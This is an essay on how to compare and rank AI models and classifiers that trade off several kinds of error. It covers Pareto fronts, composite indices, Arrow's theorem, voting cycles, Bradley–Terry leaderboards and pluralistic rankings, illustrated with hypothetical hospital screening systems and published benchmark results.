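| Reason | Evidence for it | What to publish | What could decide the choice |
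|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Every difference is reliably smaller than a stated margin | The margin for each error dimension | Price, speed or convenience |
| Trade-off | Each system has a significant advantage on a different dimension | Both advantages, and the exchange rate at which the choice flips | The user's own exchange rate |
| Too few data | The confidence intervals still allow dominance | The intervals, the number of cases and an estimate of how many more are needed | More cases |
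| No answer from the values | People who know the profiles still can't rank the systems after weighing the errors | The range of exchange rates they find reasonable | A decision by whoever is responsible for the choice |

A test that finds no difference is not enough to show that two systems are equal, because a test on a small enough sample will never detect one. For example, if A and B each make 30 unsupported statements out of 1,000, a 90% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1.3 to 1.3 percentage points. We can then call the two systems equal on this dimension within a margin of two points, but not within one.

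Several reasons can apply to the same pair. With 1,000 patients and 1,000 statements from each system, the entry for A and B would record that B raises fewer false alarms, that their rates of unsupported statements are within two points of each other, and that the data are too few to show which system misses fewer cases. If a larger study confirmed that A misses fewer cases, the entry would change to a trade-off. The hospital would then have to decide whether one point of missed cases is worse than two points of false alarms, and its doctors might find only at that stage that their values don't settle the question.

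## What a forced total order loses

A leaderboard has to rank A above B, below it or level with it, even if nobody has decided how many false alarms are as bad as one missed case. Most leaderboards do this with a composite score, so the order depends on the weights. The table gives each screening system's weighted total, where lower is better:

| Weights on misses, false alarms and unsupported statements | A | B | C | D | Ranking |
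|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 19 | 17 | 24 | 20 | B, A, D, C |
| 3, 1, 1 | 27 | 29 | 38 | 30 | A, B, D, C |
| 20, 10, 1 | 203 | 203 | 274 | 196 | D, then A and B level, then C |
| 1, 1, 10 | 46 | 44 | 60 | 74 | B, A, C, D |

Suitable weights can produce any of the eight linear extensions, so any system on the Pareto front can come first, and D can also come last. In the third row, A ranks above B if the weight on misses is raised to 25 and below B if it is lowered to 19. Everything in the ranking therefore depends on the weights, except that A and B are better than C.

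Someone who sees only the order B, A, D, C can't tell which parts of it depend on the weights. Seeing the totals doesn't help much, because B's total of 17 could also belong to a system that misses 17% of diseased patients and makes no other errors.

### Weights that look neutral

An evaluator might try to avoid the choice by drawing weights at random and counting how often each system leads. If every division of the weight among the three dimensions is equally likely, B leads in 65% of cases, A in 32.5% and D in 2.5%.

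But these shares depend on the units. If the weights apply to percentage points, A ranks above B for a third of the possible weights. If they apply to numbers of patients, and 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease, A ranks above B only when one missed case outweighs 18 false alarms, which is true for about 5% of the possible weights.

Rescaling the scores involves another hidden choice. Many composite indices set the best score on each dimension to 0 and the worst to 1 before adding them up. For the four screening systems, this gives B a total of 0.67 and A a total of 0.80, so B leads. Now add a system with the profile (7, 40, 6), which all four others dominate. Its 40% false-alarm rate widens the range on that dimension, so A's rescaled false-alarm score falls from 0.80 to 0.13. B's rescaled score for missed cases stays at 0.67, so A takes the lead, even though nobody would buy the system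 that was added. Fixed end points, such as 0% and 100%, would prevent this.

### Composite indices of current models

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index because a single benchmark usually stops distinguishing the best models within one to three years. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level at the top of the index, but Fable was well ahead on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test set in unfamiliar interactive environments. On the standard setup, Fable scored 79%, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, and Astra scored 70.3%, according to his *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

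Even these two figures depend on the choice of test setup. The standard setup lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains. With setups adapted to each developer's models, Astra scored 100% and Fable 97.7%, which reverses their order.

Two other composites rank the two models in opposite orders. Fable, at its most expensive setting, led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, while Astra came first on GDPx, a benchmark of professional tasks described in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026). The three composites cover different tasks, so each result can be correct for its own tasks.

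A composite score can also hide a trade-off that matters to some buyers. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee splits Epoch's index by subject. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164, and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but it trailed 164 to 167 on software engineering. The overall order would mislead a company that wants a model only for programming.

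A system can also rank first without being good enough. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### Arrow's conditions

Evaluators who don't want to set exchange rates can ignore the sizes of the differences and treat each metric as a voter that ranks the systems. The difficulty is then how to combine the rankings. The economist Kenneth Arrow studied this problem for people's preferences, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) calls his answer startling. He proved in 1950 that, with at least three options and two voters, no rule meets five conditions that each seem reasonable. Gordienko and colleagues restate them for benchmarks:

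- *Universal domain.* The rule works for every possible combination of rankings by the metrics.
- *Social ordering.* The result is transitive and compares every pair, though it may include ties.
- *Weak Pareto.* If every metric ranks X above Y, so does the result.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* The order of X and Y depends only on how each metric orders those two.
- *Non-dictatorship.* No single metric always gets its way.

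With two metrics, such as missed cases and false alarms, the proof is short. Suppose that X is better than Y on missed cases and worse on false alarms. The rule must still compare them, so suppose it ranks X at least as high as Y. (If it ranks Y higher, the same argument applies with the two metrics swapped.) Now add a system Z, so that the order is X, Y, Z on missed cases and Y, Z, X on false alarms:

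1. X still ranks at least as high as Y, by independence.
2. Y ranks above Z, because it is better on both metrics.
3. X therefore ranks above Z, by transitivity, although Z is better on false alarms.

By independence, X must rank above Z whenever X is better on missed cases, regardless of where Y ranks. Repeating the argument with other systems extends this to every pair. The overall ranking therefore always follows the ranking by missed cases, which makes that metric a dictator.

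The theorem doesn't apply to a weighted sum of error rates, because the sum uses the sizes of the differences. If its scales are fixed, adding a system can't change the order of two others. This is an advantage over rules that use only ranks, but the sum requires an exchange rate between the different kinds of error.

The first step of the proof also fails if the rule may leave X and Y unranked. Weymark (1984), in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, worked out what remains possible when the result must be transitive but may be incomplete. There must then be a group of voters such that the result ranks one option above another whenever all members strictly prefer it, and leaves the pair unranked whenever two members have opposite strict preferences.

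In a benchmark, the group could be missed cases alone, which would again be a dictator, or missed cases and false alarms, with unsupported statements left out. But if the rule must treat all metrics alike, the group must include every metric, and disagreement on any one of them can block a ranking. Weymark uses the theorem to characterise the strong Pareto rule, which ranks X at least as high as Y exactly when every voter does. For benchmarks, this is weak dominance.

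This is a strong argument for dominance when evaluators know only the order of the systems on each metric. It is weaker when they also know the scores and have some idea of how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose one system misses one more patient than another but raises 500 fewer false alarms. A doctor would judge this pair differently if the first system raised only one fewer false alarm, but Arrow's framework treats the two cases the same.

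### Cycles and reversals

A majority vote among the metrics satisfies independence but can fail to produce a ranking. The Marquis de Condorcet described the problem for elections in 1785. Gordienko and colleagues found it in HELM MMLU, which records several metrics for each model on the 57 subjects of the MMLU test. Three old models had these results on formal logic:

| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length of answer (bytes) |
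|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen 1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen 1.5 on accuracy and length. Qwen 1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time. But GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length, so the pairwise majorities form a cycle, and any ranking of the three must contradict at least one of them. Dominance leaves all three pairs unranked because no model beats another on all three criteria.

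Most buyers would still find the choice easy. GPT-4's accuracy is 25 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5's, and its disadvantages are 0.08 seconds and a fraction of a byte. The cycle arises because the vote counts these tiny differences as much as the large one.

Such cycles appeared in 51 of the 57 subjects. The search covered every set of three metrics from a list of six and every set of three models with complete data, which with 22 models gives about 30,000 combinations per subject. A subject was counted if any one of these combinations produced a cycle. Cycles are therefore easy to find, but the count is little evidence of how often an evaluator would meet one.

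In a broader test, the same team compared 83 sets of models using 42 sets of metrics. The majority vote was transitive in 93.65% of 198,702 cases, whereas it would be transitive in 66.64% for random rankings.

But four of the six metrics in this test measured accuracy in slightly different ways. When two of them were combined with one measure of efficiency, the majority was transitive in 99.94% of cases, largely because the two accuracy metrics usually gave the same result and so determined the majority. With one accuracy metric and two measures of efficiency, the figure fell to 80.84%. The lower figure is more relevant to evaluators whose metrics measure different things.

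Ranking systems by average rank or by mean win rate gives the same order, which is always transitive. However, both rules violate independence, because adding a system can reverse the order of two others. Gordienko and colleagues averaged ranks for accuracy, time and length among the 15 most accurate models in each subject, then added one more model. In 44 of the 57 subjects, they found an addition that reversed the order of at least one of the 105 original pairs.

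On world history, adding Llama 2 moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, behind Qwen 1.5 and GPT-3.5. Llama 2 was less accurate than the other 15 models, but it was faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5, so it pushed only Claude 3 Opus down a place on speed.

In 2024, Zhang and Hardt applied Arrow's theorem to benchmarks, treating tasks as voters. They showed a trade-off between diversity and stability. The more a benchmark's tasks differ in how they rank the models, the more its overall ranking can change for irrelevant reasons. This is awkward for benchmark designers, who add varied tasks to evaluate models more fully.

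Choosing one system requires less agreement than ranking them all. If the majority vote isn't transitive, Gordienko and colleagues suggest checking whether one system still beats every other. If none does, they take the smallest group whose members all beat every system outside it. They tried this on the 80 OpenML data sets previously used to test GSD. The vote gave a full ranking on 40 data sets and a single winner on another 21. On 18 of the remaining 19, it narrowed the seven classifiers to a shortlist.

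Winners are also more stable than full rankings. Among the HELM MMLU cases where accuracy, time and length gave a transitive order, 86% kept the same winner under any changes of up to 10% in the models' running times, but only 67% kept the same full order. Running times can easily vary this much between computers.

### Duplicated benchmarks

Equal weights often overcount a quality that several metrics measure, as when the two accuracy metrics outweighed a measure of efficiency. If evaluators list missed cases three times, an equally weighted sum has the same effect as weights of 3, 1 and 1, and A overtakes B. Evaluators may do this by accident if they include three tests that measure nearly the same skill.

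Lin and Lin (2026) studied this in *Balance of Benchmarks* with 148 benchmarks and 354 language model configurations. They collected scores from developers' own reports, which covered only 10.3% of the possible combinations. They then added copies of existing benchmarks and measured how far the models moved in the ranking. The copies contained no new information, so an ideal method would not move any model.

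Their remedy gives less weight to benchmarks with similar descriptions. A language model converts each description into a list of numbers, and the distance d between two lists gives a similarity of exp(−d²/2h²), where h sets how quickly similarity falls as d grows. A benchmark's weight is 1 divided by the sum of its similarities to all benchmarks, including itself. If a benchmark has four exact copies and nothing else resembles it, each of the five gets a weight of 1/5, so together they count as one.

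With complete copies, models moved an average of 1.95 places under equal weights and 0.63 places under the new weights. Both shifts are small in a list of 354, but the leading models are often only a place or two apart.

The correction can backfire when models report different benchmarks, because a model that reports only one of the five copies gets a fifth of the intended weight for that skill. Lin and Lin therefore calculate the weights separately for each model, from the benchmarks it reports, which removed the problem in their tests with copies.

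The new weights made the ranking more stable but not more accurate. The two methods predicted the order of the models on held-out benchmarks about equally well. Two benchmarks with similar descriptions may measure different things, and someone still has to choose h.

Exact copies don't affect dominance, because a system that is at least as good on one copy is at least as good on all of them. Near-copies can still break dominance if noise reverses a close comparison on one of them.

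Shortening a list of metrics raises the same issue. In *Metritocracy*, Procaccia, Schiffer and colleagues (2025) look for a small set of metrics that represents a large one. For every system and every cutoff, such as the top ten, the share of metrics that rank the system within the cutoff must be nearly the same in both sets. If 20 of 100 metrics rank a system first and the permitted error is four percentage points, then 16% to 24% of the chosen metrics must rank it first.

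Procaccia and colleagues prove that such a set closely reproduces the result of any rule that awards points for places. The number of metrics it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of systems. But the set also keeps the balance of the original metrics, so if half of those measure nearly the same skill, about half of the points will still depend on that skill.

### Known costs

A total order loses nothing if everyone who uses it agrees on the costs. Suppose that a hospital screens 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have the disease, and that each system writes 1,000 statements. A missed case costs €6,000, a false alarm costs €200, and correcting an unsupported statement costs €10:

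| System | Missed cases | False alarms | Unsupported statements | Total cost (€) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 108 | 30 | 45,900 |
| D | 5 | 81 | 60 | 46,800 |
| B | 6 | 72 | 30 | 50,700 |
| C | 7 | 117 | 40 | 65,800 |

The hospital should choose A, and it would gain nothing from being told that A and D are incomparable. It should still check how much the choice depends on uncertain figures, such as the cost of a missed case. With the other costs unchanged, A is cheapest if a missed case costs more than €5,100, D is cheapest between €2,100 and €5,100, and B is cheapest below €2,100. Although D led under only 2.5% of the random weightings, it is cheapest over a wide range here because unsupported statements cost little to correct.

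Adding up the harm from each error also assumes that the harm of one error doesn't depend on the others. This is wrong for a doctor who can use only flawless reports, because the first error already makes a report unusable.

Evaluators who can't quantify how bad each error is may still know which systems their users prefer. In *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) learned a weight for each benchmark question from preferences between some models, then tested whether those weights ranked other models correctly.

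For models with at least 70 billion parameters, which were excluded from training, equal weights ordered 54% of pairs correctly by helpfulness, barely better than guessing. The learned weights ordered 78% correctly. This is good evidence that a ranking built for a known purpose can be much better than a general one.

However, the preferences came from reward models, programs trained to predict what people like. With a different reward model for helpfulness, the learned weights got only 62% right, no better than the best single task. Gutierrez and colleagues also needed about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions for good results, unless they used hindsight to pick the most useful models. Few evaluators have that much data about their own users.

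### One underlying ability

A composite is also a good choice when all the metrics measure the same ability with some noise. Apparent trade-offs then come mostly from the noise, and averaging removes them. In the earlier example with five independent metrics, each comparison was right 90% of the time, but the better system won all five, as dominance requires, only 59% of the time. If the noise follows a bell curve and is equally large on each metric, the average ranks the better system first 99.8% of the time.

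Epoch's index and Lin and Lin's method both use a statistical model of this kind. In Lin and Lin's version, a model with ability θ has an expected score of Φ(a(θ − b)) on a benchmark, where Φ is the cumulative bell curve, b is the benchmark's difficulty and a measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The curves allow a comparison between a model that took only easy tests and one that took only hard ones, which a plain average does not.

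Lin and Lin also tested how well a single ability predicts new results. For models with scores on at least three of ten well-known benchmarks, a ranking based on those ten had an average correlation of 0.80 with the rankings on benchmarks held back from the fit. Using all the available benchmarks raised this to 0.84. If the scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.84 means the two rankings agree on about 82% of pairs of models.

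One ability therefore explains a lot when the models differ widely, but less among the best models, where benchmark scores are more varied. If a single ability determined expected scores, two models with the same index score would have the same expected score on every benchmark. The 8.7-point gap between Fable 5.2 and Astra on the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup is hard to reconcile with this, unless chance accounts for most of it.

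### Single-peaked rankings

Metrics can rank systems very differently and still produce a consistent majority. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black showed that this happens when the rankings are *single-peaked*. This means the systems can be arranged along a line so that, on each metric, one system ranks highest and the others rank lower the further they are from it on either side. For instance, if models are arranged by size, the smallest may rank highest on speed and one of the largest may rank highest on accuracy.

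When the number of metrics is odd, the middle one of their top-ranked systems along the same line beats every other system. It beats any system to its right because the metrics whose top-ranked system is the middle one or lies further left form a majority, and they all rank the middle system higher. The same argument works for systems to its left. Removing the middle system and repeating the argument gives second place, and so on, which produces a full ranking without cycles.

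In Gordienko and colleagues' example from MMLU's questions on human aging, GPT-4 Turbo was the most accurate of three models, GPT-3.5 was the fastest and GPT-4 gave the shortest answers. The three metrics' rankings are single-peaked when the models are ordered GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-3.5. GPT-4 is the median of the metrics' top choices, and it beats each of the other models on two of the three metrics.

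Single-peakedness held in all 57 subjects for 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics, or 41%. It held for 411 of the 415 combinations in which all the metrics measured accuracy, and for 1,015 of the 3,071, or 33%, in which at least one metric measured efficiency. It was much rarer among classifiers, where it held on seven of 63 data sets in one collection and on none of 80 in another.

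A single-peaked pattern guarantees that the majority ranking is consistent, but that ranking can still be wrong for a given user. On human aging, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were ordered by a 1.3% difference in answer length, with GPT-4's answers shorter, which nobody would notice. A user who cares mainly about accuracy is better served by GPT-4 Turbo, which the majority ranks last. The evaluator can count accuracy several times for such a user, and the rankings remain single-peaked, but she then has to choose a weight after all.

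### Published weights

Defenders of composite scores can reply that people who choose between systems use weights anyway, even if they never write them down. Published weights can at least be disputed. Kan and colleagues, for example, list the eleven subjects in GDPx, including chip design, biology, law and software engineering. They leave out government and real estate because they want to track progress where they expect the most advanced models to have the greatest impact. A government department can therefore see that its own work has no weight in the ranking and look for another benchmark.

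This reply is persuasive if evaluators also publish the separate scores. The GDPx article's subtitle ranks Astra first but also calls it bad at software engineering, so a software company knows that the overall order may not suit its needs. If the company had only the weights and not the scores, it could object to the ranking but couldn't recalculate it.

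## What a partial order leaves undecided

An evaluator who publishes only the comparisons that dominance supports leaves the remaining choices to her readers. The number of linear extensions, which are the full rankings consistent with those comparisons, measures how much she leaves open. Four systems have 24 possible rankings, and eight of them agree with the two comparisons among the screening systems (A over C and B over C). Picking one of the eight takes three bits of information, or the answers to three well-chosen yes-or-no questions.

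A hospital could first decide whether A or B is better. The loser then ranks between the winner and C, which leaves four possible places for D. Comparing D with the loser narrows these to two, and one more comparison settles the ranking. A hospital that only wants the best system needs two comparisons, A with B and then the winner with D.

### Counting the possible rankings

The count of eight comes from adding up the possible orders that begin with each system. Only A, B or D can come first, because C has systems above it. The other three systems have three possible orders if A is first, three if B is first and two if D is first.

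A computer can repeat this step for larger comparisons and store the count for each set of remaining systems. But 40 systems can produce more than a trillion such sets. *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* (Li, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026) puts the practical limit for exact counting at about 40 items, even with specialised software.

A much faster general method probably doesn't exist. In 1991 Graham Brightwell and Peter Winkler proved that counting linear extensions is #P-complete, so a fast method for it could be used to count the solutions of any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. Few computer scientists expect to find one. Calculating a system's average rank over all linear extensions is about as hard.

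Dittmer and Pak (2018), in *Counting Linear Extensions of Restricted Posets*, show that exact counting is no easier when the systems have only two error dimensions, or when no three systems form a chain of dominance. They also list easy cases, including partial orders built by repeatedly placing groups side by side or one above the other. The screening systems' order is of this kind. For harder cases, random sampling can estimate the count to within any chosen percentage in reasonable time, so the difficulty of exact counting seldom matters to an evaluator.

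### Average ranks

Averaging each system's rank over the eight linear extensions gives 1.875 for A and B, 2.5 for D and 3.75 for C. This places D below A and B and above C, although the data contain none of those comparisons, so averaging is not as neutral a way to complete the ranking as it looks.

The result also depends on irrelevant systems. Suppose a fifth system has the profile (5, 10, 7). D dominates it, and it is incomparable with A, B and C. There are now 20 linear extensions:

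| System | Average rank among four | Average rank among five |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.875 | 2.25 |
| B | 1.875 | 2.25 |
| C | 3.75 | 4.5 |
| D | 2.5 | 2 |
| Fifth system | – | 4 |

D moves from third place to first because it must now come before the fifth system, although nobody has learned anything new about A, B, C or D.

Averaging treats all eight orders as equally likely, which is hard to defend. D comes first in two of the eight (25%), but it led under only 2.5% of the random weightings of percentage points. Some orders agree with the partial order but require unusual weights.

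Statistical models can also rank systems that nobody has compared. Many leaderboards use the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each system one score and assumes that the chance of winning a vote depends only on the difference between the two systems' scores. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from votes on creative writing in Italian. Voters preferred a Llama 4 model to a GPT-4.1 model, and o3 to a Nova model, but nobody compared either model in the first pair with either model in the second. Six orders fit those votes. The Bradley–Terry model nevertheless ranked all four, with Llama first and GPT-4.1 last. Any support for that order must come indirectly, through votes on other models.

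### Objections to publishing a front

A hospital has to buy one system, and a Pareto front may not settle which one. The front shows that C is not worth considering if A or B is available. To choose among the rest, the hospital can use their profiles and weigh the errors itself, since it often knows better than the evaluator how serious a missed case would be. If nobody at the hospital can say how the errors compare, its choice will be partly arbitrary, and it would still be arbitrary if a published total order hid the fact.

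A front can also be too long to be useful, as random profiles with many dimensions showed. Real ones vary. Shan and colleagues calculated fronts from three sets of votes on language models, using kinds of request as dimensions:

| Votes on | Dimensions | Models | Models on the front |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests | 5 | 35 | 3 |
| Searches | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Images | 8 | 12 | 3 |

Shan and colleagues keep some models that the usual definition of dominance would remove, so using that definition could only make these fronts smaller. The general requests, collected up to July 2025, are the most encouraging case, although correlated scores help keep fronts small.

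Dominance can leave most pairs unranked when metrics conflict. Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Better Open-Ended Text Generation*, compared 354 combinations of a language model and a decoding strategy on coherence, diversity and predictability. More diverse text is often less coherent, and very few pairs showed clear dominance. They call Pareto fronts "hardly informative" for large benchmarks. That is a good reason to add what users know about the weights, which left only one pair of screening systems unranked, but a weaker reason to replace the front with a composite score whose weights nobody has agreed on.

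Evaluators should worry most about the objection that developers can game a front. A and B dominate C, but if C reads scans even slightly faster than both, its developer can get it onto the front by persuading the evaluator to add reading speed as a dimension. With a composite score, C's lead in speed and the weight given to speed would together have to be large enough to make up for its errors.

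Shan and colleagues use the same fact to prove how many votes an evaluator needs in the worst case. They imagine one model that is slightly better than all the others on every dimension. Raising any other model above it on a single dimension would put the raised model on the front, so the evaluator has to rule out every such change. With 35 models and five dimensions, there are 170 changes to rule out.

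Fixing the list of dimensions before anyone sees the results prevents most of this gaming. Evaluators can also publish which dimensions keep each system on the front. C would be there only because of its speed, so a hospital that doesn't care about speed could ignore it. Relying on one dimension doesn't prove gaming, since A would also leave the front if missed cases were dropped.

Some added dimensions are useful, such as cost. According to *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), Artificial Analysis's image leaderboard shows the cost of 1,000 images next to each model's rating. A cheap model with a mediocre rating belongs on the front for cost and rating, because some buyers would choose it. Shan and colleagues leave open how much their fronts depend on the choice of dimensions.

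### Swapping one system for another

Leaving pairs unranked can also cause trouble when someone chooses repeatedly. A hospital might swap A+, the version of A with slightly fewer false alarms, for B and later swap B for A, because it can't rank either pair. Each swap seems permissible, but the hospital ends up with A, which A+ dominates.

Ruth Chang suggested a case of this kind in 1997. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) uses such cases to argue that rational preferences must be complete, meaning that for any two options, a rational person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. If so, buyers ought to have a total order, perhaps with ties, even if evaluators don't publish one.

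*There are no coherence theorems*, an essay on whether advanced AI agents would need complete preferences, replies that an agent can avoid the loss by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. The hospital turned down A+ when it took B, so it must now refuse A. Since it doesn't prefer A to B, keeping B is no worse by its own standards.

The essay also argues that the rule never forces someone to act against a preference if she knows all the coming offers, can predict her later choices and has transitive preferences. Suppose the hospital can keep X or give it up for a later choice between Y and Z. It will give up X only if at least one of Y and Z is not worse than X. The rule could force a bad choice only if it excluded Y for being worse than X and left Z, which is worse than Y. But then Z would also be worse than X, so the hospital would have kept X.

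Hospitals seldom know what suppliers will offer next year. If the maker of B goes bankrupt and only A and C remain, the rule forbids both because A+ dominates them. The hospital should then break the rule and take A.

A deeper objection is that the rule makes a choice depend on the past. Suppose two hospitals both use B and are both offered A. One of them used A+ before, and the other never did. The rule forbids the first hospital to switch but allows the second to, even though each system would do the same for patients at both hospitals. Gustafsson rejects plans that bind people in this way. The blog post *On Money-Pump Arguments* identifies the assumption behind his arguments as *decision-tree separability*, roughly the idea that only the options still ahead should affect a choice. A hospital that always refuses A after giving up A+ also behaves, from then on, as if it preferred B to A.

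The hospital considers both A and B acceptable, so it may follow any habit to choose between them, and this habit avoids a foreseeable loss. The hospital doesn't need evidence that B is better than A, though the objection is right that having once used A+ provides none.

The rule doesn't prevent every mistake. A hospital that starts with A might be able to swap it for B, and then B for A+, which is better than A. If it keeps A, it hasn't broken the rule, because it has turned down only B, but it has missed A+. A stricter rule compares whole sequences of swaps and excludes any that ends with a system dominated by the final system of another available sequence.

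The hospital can protect itself more simply by choosing one reasonable set of weights and keeping it. If every swap has to lower the weighted total, no series of swaps can lead from A+ to A. The hospital can use these weights as a purchasing policy without claiming that they show which system is really better.

### Filters and stated preferences

Many buyers start with limits instead of weights. A hospital might reject any system that misses more than 5% of cases, then choose the one with the fewest false alarms. Systems A and D pass, and the hospital chooses D. If the limit were 6%, B would also pass, and the hospital would choose it because it has the fewest false alarms, at 8%.

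A limit therefore also implies an exchange rate between missed cases and false alarms. Below the limit, a further reduction in missed cases has no value, and above it, no reduction in false alarms can compensate. This makes sense when the limit reflects a real constraint, such as a legal maximum or the number of patients that specialists can examine. Otherwise, the hospital should check whether a slightly different limit would change its choice.

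If a user sets a limit on one kind of error, any system that dominates a passing system also passes, because its error is no higher. Other filters can remove a system and keep one that it dominates, as when the car buyer ruled out the silver BMW. If regulators have approved only C and D, a report that lists only A, B and D is little help because it omits C, so evaluators should publish the profiles of all the systems.

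### The most typical partial order

When evaluators test systems on many problems, each problem can produce its own partial order. Rodemann and Blocher (2024), in *Partial Rankings of Optimizers*, look for the most typical of these orders instead of merging them into a total order. They use a *depth function*, which measures how central each order is in the collection.

The depth of a point on a chart can be measured as the share of triangles with data points as corners that contain it. The version for partial orders replaces triangles with small sets of observed orders. A set contains an order if the order includes every comparison shared by all orders in the set, and only comparisons found in at least one of them. For instance, suppose one hospital's data give an order with only A above C, and another's give an order with only B above C. This set contains the order with both comparisons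 and the order with neither, but not one that ranks D above C. The depth of an order is the weighted share of suitable sets that contain it.

Rodemann and Blocher applied this to three *optimisers*, methods for training neural networks. They compared them on eight problems by the quality reached in a fixed time and the time needed to reach a fixed quality. The most typical order, with a depth of 0.65, ranked all three. The least typical, with a depth of 0.29, came from training an older kind of network on the text of *War and Peace*, where the simplest optimiser beat the other two, which were designed to improve on it.

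They suggest that benchmark designers could use such results to decide which problems to add or remove. It would be a mistake to remove a problem just because its order is unusual, since that problem might be the one most like a particular user's work. A better reason, from their own example, is that a designer may want to test only modern networks.

Garces Arias and colleagues used the same method on four ways of generating text with a small model, Mistral 7B. They used three scores for each of 1,314 Wikipedia prompts to get one partial order per prompt. The most typical order, with a depth of 0.977, placed none of the four above another. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the same kind of comparisons ranked them from first to fourth.

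This is a useful warning about the total order, but it doesn't show that the four methods are equally good. The order with no comparisons belongs to every set of orders that have no comparison in common. It therefore gets a high depth whenever dominance on single prompts is rare, even if one method has much better scores on average. Garces Arias and colleagues also treated equal scores the same as conflicting scores. The calculation is so demanding that they limited it to four of the 354 combinations, and they admit a depth is harder to interpret than an ordinary ranking.

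### Several models for different users

People may disagree about which of two models is better because they want different things from them. Evaluators can then recommend a few models, or publish a few rankings, instead of choosing one for everyone.

Moondra and colleagues studied 89,193 non-tied votes from Arena (formerly LMArena) on 52 language models in 116 languages. A single Bradley–Terry ranking gave the actual winner at least a 70% chance in only about 11% of votes. Rankings for individual languages often differed from this overall ranking. Grok 4 ranked in the top five overall but last in Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic and Hebrew.

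One study fitted 389 rankings to different languages, language families and tasks, then looked for a *portfolio*, a small set of rankings that together fit most votes. A ranking covers a vote if it gives the losing model no more than a chosen probability of winning. One method starts with the ranking that covers the most votes, then repeatedly adds the one that covers the most remaining votes. Five rankings covered over 96% of votes, compared with 21% for the single ranking at the same threshold.

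High coverage is weak evidence that voters fall into five groups with different tastes, because a vote counts as covered if any of the five rankings fits it. Even if all voters flipped coins, a ranking with widely spaced scores and its exact reverse would together cover every vote, since one of them always favours the winner. Moondra and colleagues also had no information about who cast each vote, so they couldn't separate disagreement between people from one person's inconsistency.

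Some of their rankings rest on as few as 50 votes, so large differences between scores can arise by chance. The best evidence that language matters is that scores spread out much more when votes were grouped by language than when they were grouped at random. Users also know their language before choosing a model, so a ranking for each major language would be practical. For small groups, the statistical models of Li and colleagues might be safer. They share information across groups and estimate a partial order for each one, so they can leave models unranked when a group has hardly compared them.

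Moondra and colleagues found that a portfolio of six language models covered twice as many votes as the top six in the single ranking. But each vote compares only two models, so they guessed the voter's opinion of the others by assuming that anyone whose vote fits a ranking agrees with the rest of it.

Portfolios can also reveal errors that a buyer could not avoid by switching from one candidate system to another. In a second test, Moondra and colleagues used 61 models that predict whether a criminal defendant will reoffend within two years. Their portfolio came within 0.4 of the right answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, for 84% of defendants. The other 16% had all reoffended, and all 61 models had missed them. Most of them were under 45 with few earlier offences.

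### Rankings that represent minorities

A *pluralistic leaderboard* keeps a single list but places some models that large minorities prefer near the top. *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, by Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, gives an example with six models. Sixty per cent of users rank them a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in exactly the reverse order. A Bradley–Terry ranking follows the majority, so someone who tries only its top three models will see a, b and c, the three the minority likes least.

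If each group's ranking is a separate dimension, all six models are on the Pareto front, so dominance rules none of them out. Haghtalab and colleagues narrow the choice by also using the sizes of the groups. They call a shortlist of k models *locally stable* if no more than 1/k of users prefer any single excluded model to every model on the shortlist. The shortlist a, b, c is not locally stable, because 40% of users prefer f to all three and the limit is a third. Replacing c with f makes it stable.

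The total votes for each pair of models are not enough to find such a shortlist. Haghtalab and colleagues describe another group of users with the same totals for every pair, in which everyone's favourite is a, b or c. To tell the two groups apart, a leaderboard has to ask each user for several comparisons. Their method picks a few models that suit many users, finds the users whom those models don't suit, picks more models for them, and so on.

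Haghtalab and colleagues prove that the share of users who prefer an excluded model to every model on a shortlist of k is at most about 16/k. This guarantees nothing for shortlists of 16 or fewer, since no share can exceed 100%, and the guarantee for a complete ranking is weaker still. Their simulations are more encouraging. They created artificial users whose tastes followed the Arena rankings for 20 kinds of prompt. When users interested in the same kind of prompt had very similar tastes, the Bradley–Terry ranking failed the test for the top four and the top five, while the new rankings passed for every length of list. How real users would fare is still unclear, because the method has to choose which models each person compares and so can't use votes already cast.

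A high place on such a list means that a model serves people whom the models above it don't. In the example, f would rank above c, although 60% of users prefer c. Readers could easily mistake a high place for a sign of general quality, and may then choose badly.

### How people use unranked results

There is little evidence on how readers use partial rankings. Moondra and colleagues measured how well rankings fit votes, and Haghtalab and colleagues simulated users, but neither team tested whether people chose better with a partial ranking. Jung and colleagues gave an interface with adjustable weights to only ten people.

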